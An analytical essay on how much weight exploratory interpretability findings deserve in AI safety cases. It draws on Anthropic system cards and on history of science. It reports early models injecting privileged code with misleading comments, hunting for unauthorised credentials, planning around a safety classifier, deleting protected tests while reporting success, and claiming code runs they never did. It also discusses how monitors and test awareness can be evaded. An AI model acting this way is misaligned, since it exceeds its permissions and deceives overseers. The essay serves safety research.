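# What standing exploratory interpretability findings should have in AI safety arguments

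## What is an exploratory interpretability finding, and what is a safety argument?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A language model is a neural network with billions of learned numbers, called weights. Its developers choose how to train it, but they do not design the computations that the weights carry out. Researchers therefore examine the model's internals, which are its weights and the numbers it computes while processing text. Much of this work begins without a fixed hypothesis, and some of its findings appear in published arguments about whether a model is safe to release.

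Anthropic's system card, or published safety report, for its AI model Claude Mythos Preview describes a typical case. An early version of the model needed to edit files it had no permission to edit. It found a way to inject code that would run with higher privileges, and wrote the code to disable itself afterwards. In a code comment, it gave the harmless explanation that this kept later file comparisons clean. Researchers looked at which of the model's internal "features" were active along the transcript. At the line that set off the exploit, they saw a feature they had taken to represent concealed or deceptive actions.

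The feature's activity at that line is an observation. Saying that the model's internal state had something to do with concealment requires trusting the feature's label. Saying that the model was trying to hide what it had done is a claim about the cause of its behaviour, and saying that it tends to hide what it does is a claim about a great many conversations that nobody has looked at. Someone deciding whether to release the model cares mostly about this last claim, which is the furthest from the observation.

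### What the tools read and what they change

At each layer of the network, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for each word or piece of a word. A *feature* is a direction in the space of these vectors that researchers take to stand for a concept and usually label in words. They work with directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets a stricter standard, requiring that a feature both predict the concept and causally affect how the concept shows up in behaviour. Labelling a direction after reading examples can establish at most that it predicts the concept.

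A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that researchers train to split activations into features. For an activation h, it computes a list of feature strengths z and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, h ≈ Dz. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty on total feature strength, so that only a few features are active at once. Training doesn't label the features, so a person or another language model reads the passages where each feature is most active and writes down what they seem to have in common.

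A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read one property off a model's activations. Training it requires labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, so the researchers must already know what they are looking for. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, distinguishes tasks in which the concept is an input supplied by the researcher from tasks in which it is the tool's output. It concludes that SAEs are useful for the second kind of task even if other methods beat them at the first.

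A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two networks that start out as copies of the model under study. One turns the activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that their NLAs recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. The training objective doesn't require the sentences to be true, and some are false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, shows an example in which the explanation of a rhyming couplet mentions a white jacket that isn't in the text.

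SAEs, probes and NLAs only read a model's activations, whereas *steering* changes them. Researchers add or subtract a direction while the model runs and observe how its behaviour changes. The direction often comes from one of those reading tools. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an NLA explanation that mentioned a planned rhyme on "rabbit" and rewrote it to be about a mouse. They turned both versions back into activations and steered with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

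Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but the effect may not be the one its label suggests. When Anthropic amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model was searching for credentials, the model stopped and refused more often, and so searched less.

### How a hypothesis meets its data

An *exploratory finding* is a result whose hypothesis researchers formed, or chose from among many, by looking at the data that supports it. The concealment reading fits this description if the researchers noticed the active feature first and then asked what it meant. In a *confirmatory test*, researchers fix the hypothesis, data, analysis and pass mark before they see the outcome. A *lead* is an exploratory finding used only to decide what to investigate or test next. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes the same basic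 distinction between confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses specified in advance, and exploratory research, which generates them from observed patterns. Preregistration, which means recording the hypotheses and analysis plan with a date before seeing the results, lets outsiders check whether a result is confirmatory or exploratory.

Elsewhere, people use "exploratory" and "confirmatory" more loosely. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* points out that some people ask whether the hypothesis came first, others ask whether the analysis was planned, and that people often treat these as the same question. But a researcher may expect to find signs of deception and still try six ways of measuring it without having planned the analysis.

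In a confirmatory test of the concealment feature, the researchers might collect 200 new transcripts, in half of which a model hides a change it has made. Before running anything, they would write down that the feature will pass a stated threshold in at least 80 of the hiding transcripts and in no more than 5 of the others. The SAE, layer and feature would be the same as before, but this prediction could fail, whereas the first reading could not have failed because the researchers came up with it after seeing the feature active. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* calls it circular to "test" a hypothesis on the data that generated it.

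The same tool can produce exploratory or confirmatory results. Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview with two sets of SAE features. One set corresponded to concepts the researchers had listed beforehand, including deception, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and distress. The other consisted of features they had happened to notice while reading individual transcripts. The pipeline flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Listing concepts in advance without predicting what they would do did not make even the first set a confirmatory test, because the pipeline had a threshold for flagging transcripts but no criterion for whether the model passed, and people then reviewed the most concerning clusters by hand.

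A method that seems designed to test hypotheses can also produce exploratory findings. If a researcher trains a probe at each of sixty layers and reports the layer where it worked best, that finding is exploratory.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many groups, makes a similar distinction within the method itself. It divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each component does, and testing those descriptions, which it calls hypotheses. The label "concealment" on a feature comes from the second step, and a transcript viewer displays it the same way whether or not anyone has tested it.

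### Hypothesis-free is not theory-free

A researcher who scrolls through the features active on a transcript may have no hypothesis about what is there, but what they see still depends on earlier decisions.

An exploratory finding depends partly on which model is studied. Anthropic ran its analyses on several early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and warns that their behaviour may not be fully representative of the final model's. The finding also depends on the layer. Anthropic trained its SAE on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the network, so it could miss concepts that the model handles elsewhere. The SAE's designers also choose the size of its dictionary, the set of features it learns, and how many features may be active at once. Barez and colleagues report limits from 32 to 150 active features for one common design. The method also assumes that concepts correspond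 to directions in the model's activation space. Barez and colleagues list this assumption among the field's unproven hypotheses and cite counterexamples, though they think it is a useful approximation in some settings.

NLAs also build in assumptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable unless they first trained the two networks on summaries written by another Claude model. After full training, the explanations still have the style of those summaries, with short paragraphs under topic headings. When an NLA explanation reads like a sensible analyst's notes, that is partly because of the summaries used at the start.

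*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues in statistical terms that researchers choose both what to explain and what kind of object counts as an explanation, and that no single explanation of a network is the correct one. The paper concedes that its own framework cannot stop anyone from choosing a combination that favours the explanation they prefer. This matters most for a safety argument when a search finds nothing. An SAE can identify only the concepts in its dictionary, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that its coverage can have unpredictable gaps.

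### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted the practice. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) suggests starting with a vague claim, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe", and breaking it into concrete ones, such as that the model's weights will not leave the server. It sorts the supporting arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to do the harm, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy enough not to try, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Findings about a model's internals bear most directly on trustworthiness, because arguments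 from inability and control require little knowledge of what the model is inclined to do.

A common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is the data or test results at the bottom, and arguments explain why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough to support the claim above. A *defeater* is a stated reason to doubt some part of this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which challenge a claim directly, from undermining ones, which challenge the evidence, and undercutting ones, which challenge the step from evidence to claim. An invented case for a coding assistant might look like this:

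- Claim A: the assistant will not get a harmful change past the engineers at this company.
  - Argument: for that to happen, the assistant must hide a change and code review must miss it.
  - Claim B: the assistant does not hide changes.
    - Evidence: in 5,000 test transcripts, no feature related to concealment was active.
    - Argument: if the assistant were hiding something, such a feature would be active.
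    - Undercutting defeater: the SAE may have no feature for this kind of hiding.
    - Undermining defeater: the transcripts came from an earlier version of the assistant.
    - Rebutting defeater: in one transcript from ordinary use, a "concealment" feature was active while the assistant deleted a log.
  - Claim C: code review would catch a hidden change.
    - Evidence: testers planted 50 hidden changes, and reviewers caught 49.

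*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which uses this notation, asks the writer of a case to explain what has been done about each defeater or why it is no cause for concern. Some defeaters will stay open anyway. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case with a table of defeaters. One open entry is that continued use of AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, with a remark that more evidence cannot solve this. An open defeater does not by itself defeat the case. Many of those in the table would defeat an argument from inability alone, but they matter less there because the case also relies on controls. Likewise, in the invented example, a doubt about claim B does less damage if claim C is well supported.

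### Alarm, explanation, reassurance

A finding about internals can do three different jobs in such a structure.

An exploratory finding can raise an alarm. In one training episode, Anthropic's monitoring flagged a transcript because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active, and the transcript showed the model searching the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade its work. In a safety case, an alarm is a rebutting defeater, which someone then has to answer.

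An exploratory finding can explain an incident. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA explanations of one such transcript and found repeated references to the user's first language "really" being Russian. This led them to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Such an explanation can support the claim that developers know why something went wrong and have removed the cause. The NLA reading was a lead, and anyone with access to the faulty data could check it without using an NLA.

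An exploratory finding can also be reassuring. In another episode, Claude Mythos Preview was under instructions not to read certain database records, and wrote a search query so broad that the forbidden answer appeared in the results. Anthropic reports that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, and takes this to suggest a genuine accident. A reassuring finding enters a safety argument as evidence for a claim, and it needs more support than other findings do. AISI observes that trust in negative evidence requires a positive argument that the search was reliable. The same transcript provides a little of that support, because features associated with cheating did become active once the answer had appeared, so the SAE had features for this kind of behavior. The transcript does not show how often the SAE would miss it.

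The question is whether an exploratory finding can serve any of these purposes or can only suggest what to test next. One simple answer is that it is only a lead. On this view, researchers chose the hypothesis because it fitted the data, so the same data cannot also support it, and the safety case should give the finding no weight until there are results from a fresh test. The other simple answer is that it is evidence like any other. On this view, an observation supports a claim to the extent that it would be surprising if the claim were false, regardless of when someone thought of the claim. Under the first answer, the concealment feature at the exploit line is a reason to run the test on 200 transcripts. Under the second, it is already evidence, and its strength depends on how often the same feature is active when a model writes innocent code.

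## How do developers use such findings in safety arguments today?

In the documents it publishes about its models, Anthropic treats some exploratory findings as leads and others as evidence. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on the model's internals. A companion document, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), is closer to a safety case. In it, Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to attempt seriously harmful actions of its own accord, and that monitoring and security measures lower the chance that an attempt would succeed. Anthropic puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Other developers may use such findings differently.

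### Alarms during training

The monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview described earlier took place during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. For each concept on the researchers' prepared list, an automated pipeline built pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, and they used these pairs to find matching SAE features.

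With a threshold at the 99th percentile of a calibration set, each feature will flag about 1 percent of transcripts that resemble that set, however well the model behaves. Fifty features that fired independently would together flag about 40 percent. Most flags therefore mean very little, and the pipeline needed several more steps to find the ones that mattered. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline then dropped clusters in which a feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. Researchers read the most concerning of the remaining clusters.

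One of these was the episode in which a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria. The feature only needed to prompt someone to open the transcript, so it would have been just as useful with the wrong label. The transcript showed the model's commands, and the model did eventually find files that specified the criteria.

In another episode, the label matters more. The model had to make a code change that involved deleting some files, but a bug in the training environment left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic worries that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it internally represents doing so as morally wrong, and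 that this lesson could spread to other situations. Anyone can check that the deletion tool was missing, and the bug needs fixing whatever the feature represents. But the claim that the model represented its action as wrong depends on the label. If the feature really responds to something milder, such as departing from instructions, there is less to worry about.

Anthropic sometimes adjusted training to fix problems that the pipeline had uncovered, but it never used the features' activity as a direct training signal. If it had penalised the model whenever a deception feature was active, the model might have learned to deceive without activating the feature, and monitoring the feature would no longer have detected the deception.

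Anthropic presents these episodes as a few examples out of many, and as evidence that this kind of monitoring can be useful. A few real catches are enough to show that. A safety case that relied on the monitor would also need to estimate how many bad episodes it missed, which can't be done from a selection of catches.

### What the model was aware of

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task, and Anthropic examined the model's internals to explain why. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign. The user replied, "But you did it before!", and the model searched for credentials that nobody had given it. Features labelled as security risks and unsafe code were active during the search, most strongly during its more invasive steps.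 Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, the half of an NLA that turns activations into text, and its descriptions included "longshot" and "risky".

Anthropic finds no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, but thinks both tools indicate it was aware that those actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary. To explain why the model went ahead anyway, Anthropic points to other active features, with labels such as persisting after failure and discovering a reward. It speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk.

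Even the limited conclusion requires a comparison with authorized work, which would be easy to make. The same features might be just as active in a security engineer's assistant with full permission to inspect stored credentials, because it would also be handling security-sensitive material. If so, their activity would show that the model represented the subject matter, but little about whether it thought it was crossing a line. The same ambiguity arose in the monitoring pipeline, which dropped transcripts in which the model was only reading about deception.

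In a second session, a safety classifier, a separate system that checks what the model does, blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate and then planned a workaround. A "policy violation" feature was active during the first attempt and the acknowledgement. Features related to evasion and secrecy were active as the model wrote out its plan, although the plan mentioned neither. The verbalizer's descriptions, however, presented the workaround as legitimate, and one included the phrase "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". The classifier also caught the workaround, and the model then wrote a clean script.

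Anthropic reconciles the two readings by saying that the features track the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic arrived at it after seeing both readings. If the descriptions had mentioned guilt, the secrecy features would have seemed to confirm it. Since the features could have been interpreted to fit either kind of description, the descriptions actually observed give little support to Anthropic's explanation.

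The two tools also disagreed when the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10 percent of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the descriptions and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. But when the model wrote the overly broad database query, Anthropic took the absence of concerning features as a sign that the query was an accident. Features for cheating became active later in the database episode, which partly justifies treating the two absences differently, but Anthropic had not stated a rule beforehand for when the absence of a feature counts as evidence.

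Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may make up details, and regards a concept as solidly supported if the descriptions mention it consistently, especially at several positions in the text. Checking for repetition guards well against random errors but less well against systematic ones. For example, if the verbalizer tends to write about graders whenever a transcript contains software tests, it will do so at many positions in the same transcript.

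Each of these readings explains an action visible in the transcript by adding a claim about the model's state of mind. The action alone shows that the model can behave badly. The added claim matters when choosing a remedy, because a model that fails to notice a boundary needs different training from one that notices it and crosses it anyway.

### Steering as a follow-up

Anthropic tested some of its explanations by steering. It started with real coding sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. The researchers cut off each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue it repeatedly. The model was less likely to do damage if it deliberated first.

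They then steered with what Anthropic calls "a large panel of candidate features", which they chose because the labels suggested they might be relevant. The panel included SAE features, emotion vectors and persona vectors. An emotion vector is a direction that researchers derive from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel that emotion. A persona vector comes from comparing activations when models are prompted to act with different personalities. Three groups of directions had reliable effects:

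- "Peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage.
- Frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and do less damage.
- "Perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" also made it deliberate more and do less damage.

Anthropic did not quite expect the results for emotions. It suggests an analogy with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when in a bad mood.

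When researchers try many candidates, some will seem to work by luck. Out of 100 directions with no effect, about five would give a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero. Luck is a poor explanation here, though, because directions of the same kind had similar effects. In transcripts without steering, the researchers also found that positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before comparable turns in which the model stopped to reason. The analogy with human rumination, however, came after the result, and neither experiment tests it.

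The results for the "unsafe and risky code" feature were more surprising. As described earlier, amplifying it in the credentials transcript made the model refuse more and search for credentials less. Subtracting it also reduced the search, but in this case the model didn't consider looking for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

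Anthropic concludes that such features have two roles. They make a forbidden action more salient, which can encourage it, and they carry a negative connotation, which can trigger a refusal when strong enough. As support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and high in arousal. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. That is a slight resemblance on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, although two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would usually be even closer to 0.

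This result is a problem for using the feature as an automatic safeguard. If strong activity can come before either a harmful action or a refusal, a rule that halts the model above some threshold may halt it just as it is about to refuse. The feature's label doesn't indicate this, and the researchers learned it only by intervening.

Anthropic was less successful at explaining how training had changed the model. It took transcripts that ended just before a misaligned action and compared how the model continued them before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased the most, while concealment and destructive actions had become somewhat less common. The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases,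 searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour turned up examples that had reinforced it.

The instability of features is also a problem for the other steering results, because they come from early versions of the model. Anthropic believes that the destructive and overeager behaviour became much rarer and less severe in the final version. If a feature's effect can change between versions, a finding about what it does in an early version is only a lead for studying the released model.

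### Reassurance in the risk update

The Alignment Risk Update uses findings about model internals for reassurance, and mentions them much less than the system card does. In one discussion of earlier models, Anthropic argues that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were not capable enough to hide harmful goals reliably across so much use, so some warning signs would have appeared. It adds that it is "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it has done on recent models, where "white-box" means examining a model's internals.

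Anthropic does not name a particular finding there. Much of what it reports from inside Claude Mythos Preview is alarming or explanatory, so the reassurance presumably comes from what it did not find, such as signs of a hidden goal. A "limited amount" of work gives little reason to trust a search that found nothing. The remark does little harm to the argument, though, because the reasoning about capabilities and warning signs would be the same without it.

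Steering has a larger role in the risk update. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the results misleading. To see how often this might happen, Anthropic examined transcripts from its automated audits, in which another AI model puts the studied model through simulated scenarios, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. Anthropic found no sign of test awareness in 83.0 percent of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 percent and awareness in 7.6 percent. In most of the aware turns, the model did not mention its suspicion, and the evidence came from the verbalizer. A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. As a control, Anthropic looked at about 2,700 turns from real internal use and found awareness in only seven.

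If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, suppressing that suspicion should make it behave worse. Anthropic used matched prompts to build three directions, representing awareness of being tested, sensitivity to being monitored, and behaving differently when unobserved. It subtracted each one while rerunning audits on an early version of the model. For comparison, it also steered with irrelevant directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

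Suppressing the three directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse it. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

This is much closer to a confirmatory test than the readings of individual transcripts are. The researchers had a reason to expect misbehaviour if the worry was justified, and they intervened and used a control. A dramatic increase would have counted against the model. It is less clear how large an increase would have been acceptable, so calling it "moderate" is still a judgement made after seeing the results.

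In the risk update, Anthropic concludes that data from real use and the steering results together make it unlikely that test awareness has undermined its assessment. Data from real use is the main support, because a model in ordinary use is not in a test. Steering is there to cover extreme and adversarial situations that rarely come up in ordinary use. Anthropic states the limits of this plainly:

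- It has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal misbehaviour that the model hides when it suspects a test.
- Published research gives some support to the method in general, but nobody has shown that this carries over to Anthropic's own setting.
- It did not apply steering in its most realistic audits, where the model could use real tools on isolated computers.

The argument therefore relies most on steering where there is the least other evidence. A behavioural audit cannot easily supply that evidence, because the steering was meant to show that the audit could be trusted. In a recent exercise, Anthropic's audit also missed the flaw in a deliberately misaligned model.

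### From a 2024 sketch to the latest system cards

Interpretability once seemed likely to have a more formal role. In 2024 Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. One sketch based a safety case on interpretability, named features of high concern, and included a rollback rule. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, another interpretability researcher, asked how anyone could find such features at all.

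This question is hard because the most important features are for behaviour that researchers may never have seen in the model. They can write examples of the behaviour and look for features that respond to them, or search the model for features and label what they find. Anthropic did both with Claude Mythos Preview. But a feature that responds to written examples of deception may not respond to the model's own deception, and the label on a feature that someone noticed in a transcript is exploratory.

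Anthropic's practice can tolerate such labels because less depends on them. Under a rollback rule, a mislabelled feature could lead a developer to withdraw a safe model or leave a dangerous one running. In the monitoring pipeline, a false alarm takes some reading time. A missed problem still matters, but Anthropic has other ways of catching bad behaviour. The drawback of this flexibility is that no published rule connects a finding to a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains about risk assessment in general, saying that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but the marginal judgements are then "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

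Anthropic's later system cards describe broader monitoring. The *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for most of post-training, instead of sampling them periodically as before. The probes covered areas of concern that Anthropic had specified beforehand, such as dishonesty and reward hacking. One of them, for "feeling bored", unexpectedly flagged a real problem with no obvious connection to boredom. The model had used a finished solution it found in a project's history without telling the user.

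Anthropic also gave an AI investigator access to an NLA and told it to look for places where the model's internal representations were inconsistent with its stated reasoning. This is a sensible way to detect concealment, but it also selects for the NLA's mistakes. If the NLA's output describes a motive the model doesn't have, that motive will usually be missing from the model's text, so it will look just like one the model is hiding.

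Anthropic cautions that an NLA description on its own indicates only that the model associates its situation with a concept, and doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. But in the summary at the front of the same card, Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses of the model's reckless actions "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Someone who reads only the summary will come away with a stronger claim than the caution allows.

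The study of grader awareness in the same card is more systematic. Anthropic ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each coding transcript, and a Claude model judged whether the results showed awareness of a grader. Awareness was more common in training environments that Anthropic had classed as high-risk for grader exploitation, and it increased during training. Results from separate probes broadly matched those from the NLA, although SAEs again found nothing. Steering against awareness reduced the model's reward and certain presentation habits, such as flagging minor decisions as judgement calls and drawing attention to its own good conduct.

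Here the exploratory readings led to measured rates, a check with a second tool and an intervention. Anthropic concludes that the results give no cause for concern about the model's alignment, but acknowledges that it has no direct evidence on whether grader awareness makes a model more inclined to exploit tasks in general. It notes that steering a model towards grader awareness and looking for more exploitative behaviour would test this directly. The study also used a version of the model that differed from the final one in important ways.

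Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) places its white-box analysis in a section on whether the alignment assessment can be trusted. Monitoring of the model's behaviour first flagged transcripts, which an AI investigator then examined with an NLA. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. A Claude model grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. Anthropic lists ten patterns, including "awareness of wrongdoing" and knowingly failing an evaluation.

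In one example, the model had no means of running code in a chat but told the user that one of two game strategies had won decisively "in my runs". The transcript alone shows that this was false. The further claim that the model knew it was false, and was therefore lying rather than mistaken, depends entirely on the NLA's descriptions, one of which stated that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

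Anthropic finds the ten patterns consistent with those in earlier models and does not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment. That consistency is reassuring only to the extent that the patterns were harmless in the earlier models. If the descriptions are accurate, the model knowingly does something wrong and calls it routine, which Anthropic should address more fully. If the descriptions are too unreliable to cause concern, benign ones should not provide much reassurance either.

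Anthropic has made the structure of its risk argument more explicit. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out numbered claims, one of which is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment. This makes it easier to see which claim a new finding would support or challenge. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

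## What can exploratory experiments establish, according to philosophers of science?

Anthropic has published no rule for deciding which exploratory findings are leads and which are evidence, but an older view in the philosophy of science supplies a simple one. It separates the *context of discovery*, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which scientists find out whether the idea is right. On this view, whether an idea came from a dream or from months of tinkering in a laboratory has no bearing on whether it is true. Feest and Devezer explain in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)* that people have often taken this to mean that scientific rationality lies only in the logic of testing, and that no rational method governs how scientists arrive at their theories.

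On this view, an experiment that tests no hypothesis can suggest ideas but cannot support them, so the concealment feature in the exploit transcript would be only a lead. Philosophers of science have long considered this reading of the distinction a mistake, though they disagree about why. One criticism comes from historians who studied what experimenters do when they have no theory to test.

### Between testing and fumbling

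In 1997, Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian independently published papers on what both called "exploratory experimentation". Steinle's paper, *Entering New Fields*, argued that such experimentation follows systematic guidelines even though no specific theory drives it, and that it is typical of periods when researchers lack a theory or even the concepts to build one. Steinle later wrote in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016) that there is a broad field "between theory testing and mindless fumbling about with an apparatus".

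Steinle thinks philosophers overlooked exploratory experimentation partly because they relied on scientists' published accounts. A published paper presents results in an orderly way, often in terms that the researchers did not have when they started. Laboratory notes give a better picture of how the researchers reached those results.

Steinle's case studies come mostly from early research on electricity and magnetism. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, draws four characteristics from them:

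- The experimenter systematically varies many conditions of the experiment.
- The aim is to find stable empirical rules, often of the form "if this, then that".
- Stating these rules often requires new concepts, or changes to old ones.
- The experimenter tries to strip the set-up down to the conditions that the effect cannot do without.

Other historians have found similar practices elsewhere. In *Verification and Variation*, Trumpler identifies five kinds of experiment that German researchers used in the 1790s to explore the new phenomenon in Galvani's electrical experiments without testing theoretical predictions. Some checked the first reports, and others simplified the procedure.

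Burian studied the biologist Jean Brachet, who wanted to know where nucleic acids were in the cell and how their presence related to the cell's development. Each of his staining and chemical techniques could have produced a misleading result, so Brachet's group checked them against one another. They could then say where and when a substance was present before anyone had settled what it did.

### Ampère's needle

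In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire joining the two ends of a battery turns a nearby compass needle. Physicists were used to thinking of forces as attractions and repulsions, but the needle tended to turn crosswise to the wire. They could easily repeat the effect but struggled to describe it. According to Steinle, an account of a single arrangement of battery, wire and needle often took half a page, with positions given by compass points, and it applied only to that arrangement.

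André-Marie Ampère, a mathematician in Paris, took up the problem that September. One question was which property of the battery affected the needle. His *Memoir Presented to the Royal Academy of Sciences, October 2, 1820* distinguishes electric tension, which an electrometer detects while the ends of the battery are unconnected, from electric current, which flows once a conductor joins them. Ampère laid a needle on a horizontal battery and saw no effect while the ends were apart. When he joined them, the needle turned at once, and when he broke the circuit, it went back. Joining the ends makes the tension almost disappear, so tension could not have turned the needle.

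He then varied the circuit. The needle moved only slightly when the circuit included pure water, which conducts poorly, and moved further when he added nitric acid to the water. Distance from the battery did not matter, because a long wire could carry the effect to a distant needle.

To state a general rule, Ampère needed a new way to describe directions. He imagined an observer lying along the wire and facing the needle, with the current running from feet to head. The end of the needle that normally points north then always moves to the observer's left. The phrase "to the left of the current" replaced the half-page descriptions and covered every position of the wire.

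Ampère could now apply the rule to the battery, where nobody had looked. He placed one needle on the battery and another above the connecting wire, and they turned in opposite directions. When he moved the second needle below the wire, both turned the same way. The rule predicts both results if the current also runs through the battery, in the opposite direction to the current in the wire alongside it. If the needles had moved differently, Ampère would have had to give up either the rule or the idea that the current completes a circuit through the battery.

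Before testing any theory of magnetism, Ampère had established that current affects the needle and tension does not, that the direction in which the needle turns follows a simple rule, and that the rule holds for the battery as well as the wire. These findings did not depend on knowing what a current is. Ampère thought it was two electric fluids flowing in opposite directions. Physicists later abandoned this idea, but textbooks were still teaching his rule in the twentieth century.

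His next step was less purely exploratory, because he had come to suspect that magnets are made of circulating currents and was looking for forces between one current and another. He mounted two parallel wires, one fixed and one free to swing, and found that they attracted each other when their currents ran in the same direction and repelled each other when the directions were opposite. "It is not a question here of explaining these new phenomena," he wrote, but a few pages later he declared it hardly possible to doubt that magnets contain such currents.

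That claim needed much more support than the needle rule did. Ampère and Michael Faraday both started from Ørsted's discovery, but within about a year they had developed incompatible ways of thinking about it. Ampère worked with forces acting at a distance between tiny elements of current, while Faraday worked with lines of force. Physicists still disagreed over the two approaches decades later. Both sides had to explain the regularities Ampère found, and those regularities could not settle which side was right.

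One successful case does not show how much exploration contributed to the success. *The providential timing of scientific discovery* (Hofmann, 2026) lists Ampère's exploratory experiments as one of several reasons for his rapid progress, along with his metaphysical views, his position outside the dominant school of French physics, and the luck that Ørsted's discovery came at a calm point in Ampère's life.

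### How much theory an explorer can use

Ampère started with little theory, but modern scientists usually have a great deal when they explore. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, argues that "wide" instruments, which measure many features of a system at once, can make exploration more efficient than testing hypotheses one by one. With a DNA microarray, for example, biologists looking for genes that regulate cell division in yeast can measure the activity of thousands of genes without first guessing which ones matter. They rely on background theory about what genes do, but don't need a theory about any particular gene.

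An SAE is a wide instrument in this sense, since it measures the strength of thousands of features at every word. But microarrays are informative because biologists use them to compare tissues in different conditions, such as cells exposed to a chemical and cells left alone. Reading thousands of features on one transcript gives many measurements of a single condition, with no second condition to compare them to.

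The philosopher Kenneth Waters distinguishes theory-informed experiments from theory-driven ones. Researchers doing exploratory experiments may use theory to build their instruments and interpret their data, as long as they don't use a theory of the phenomenon to restrict which findings they look for.

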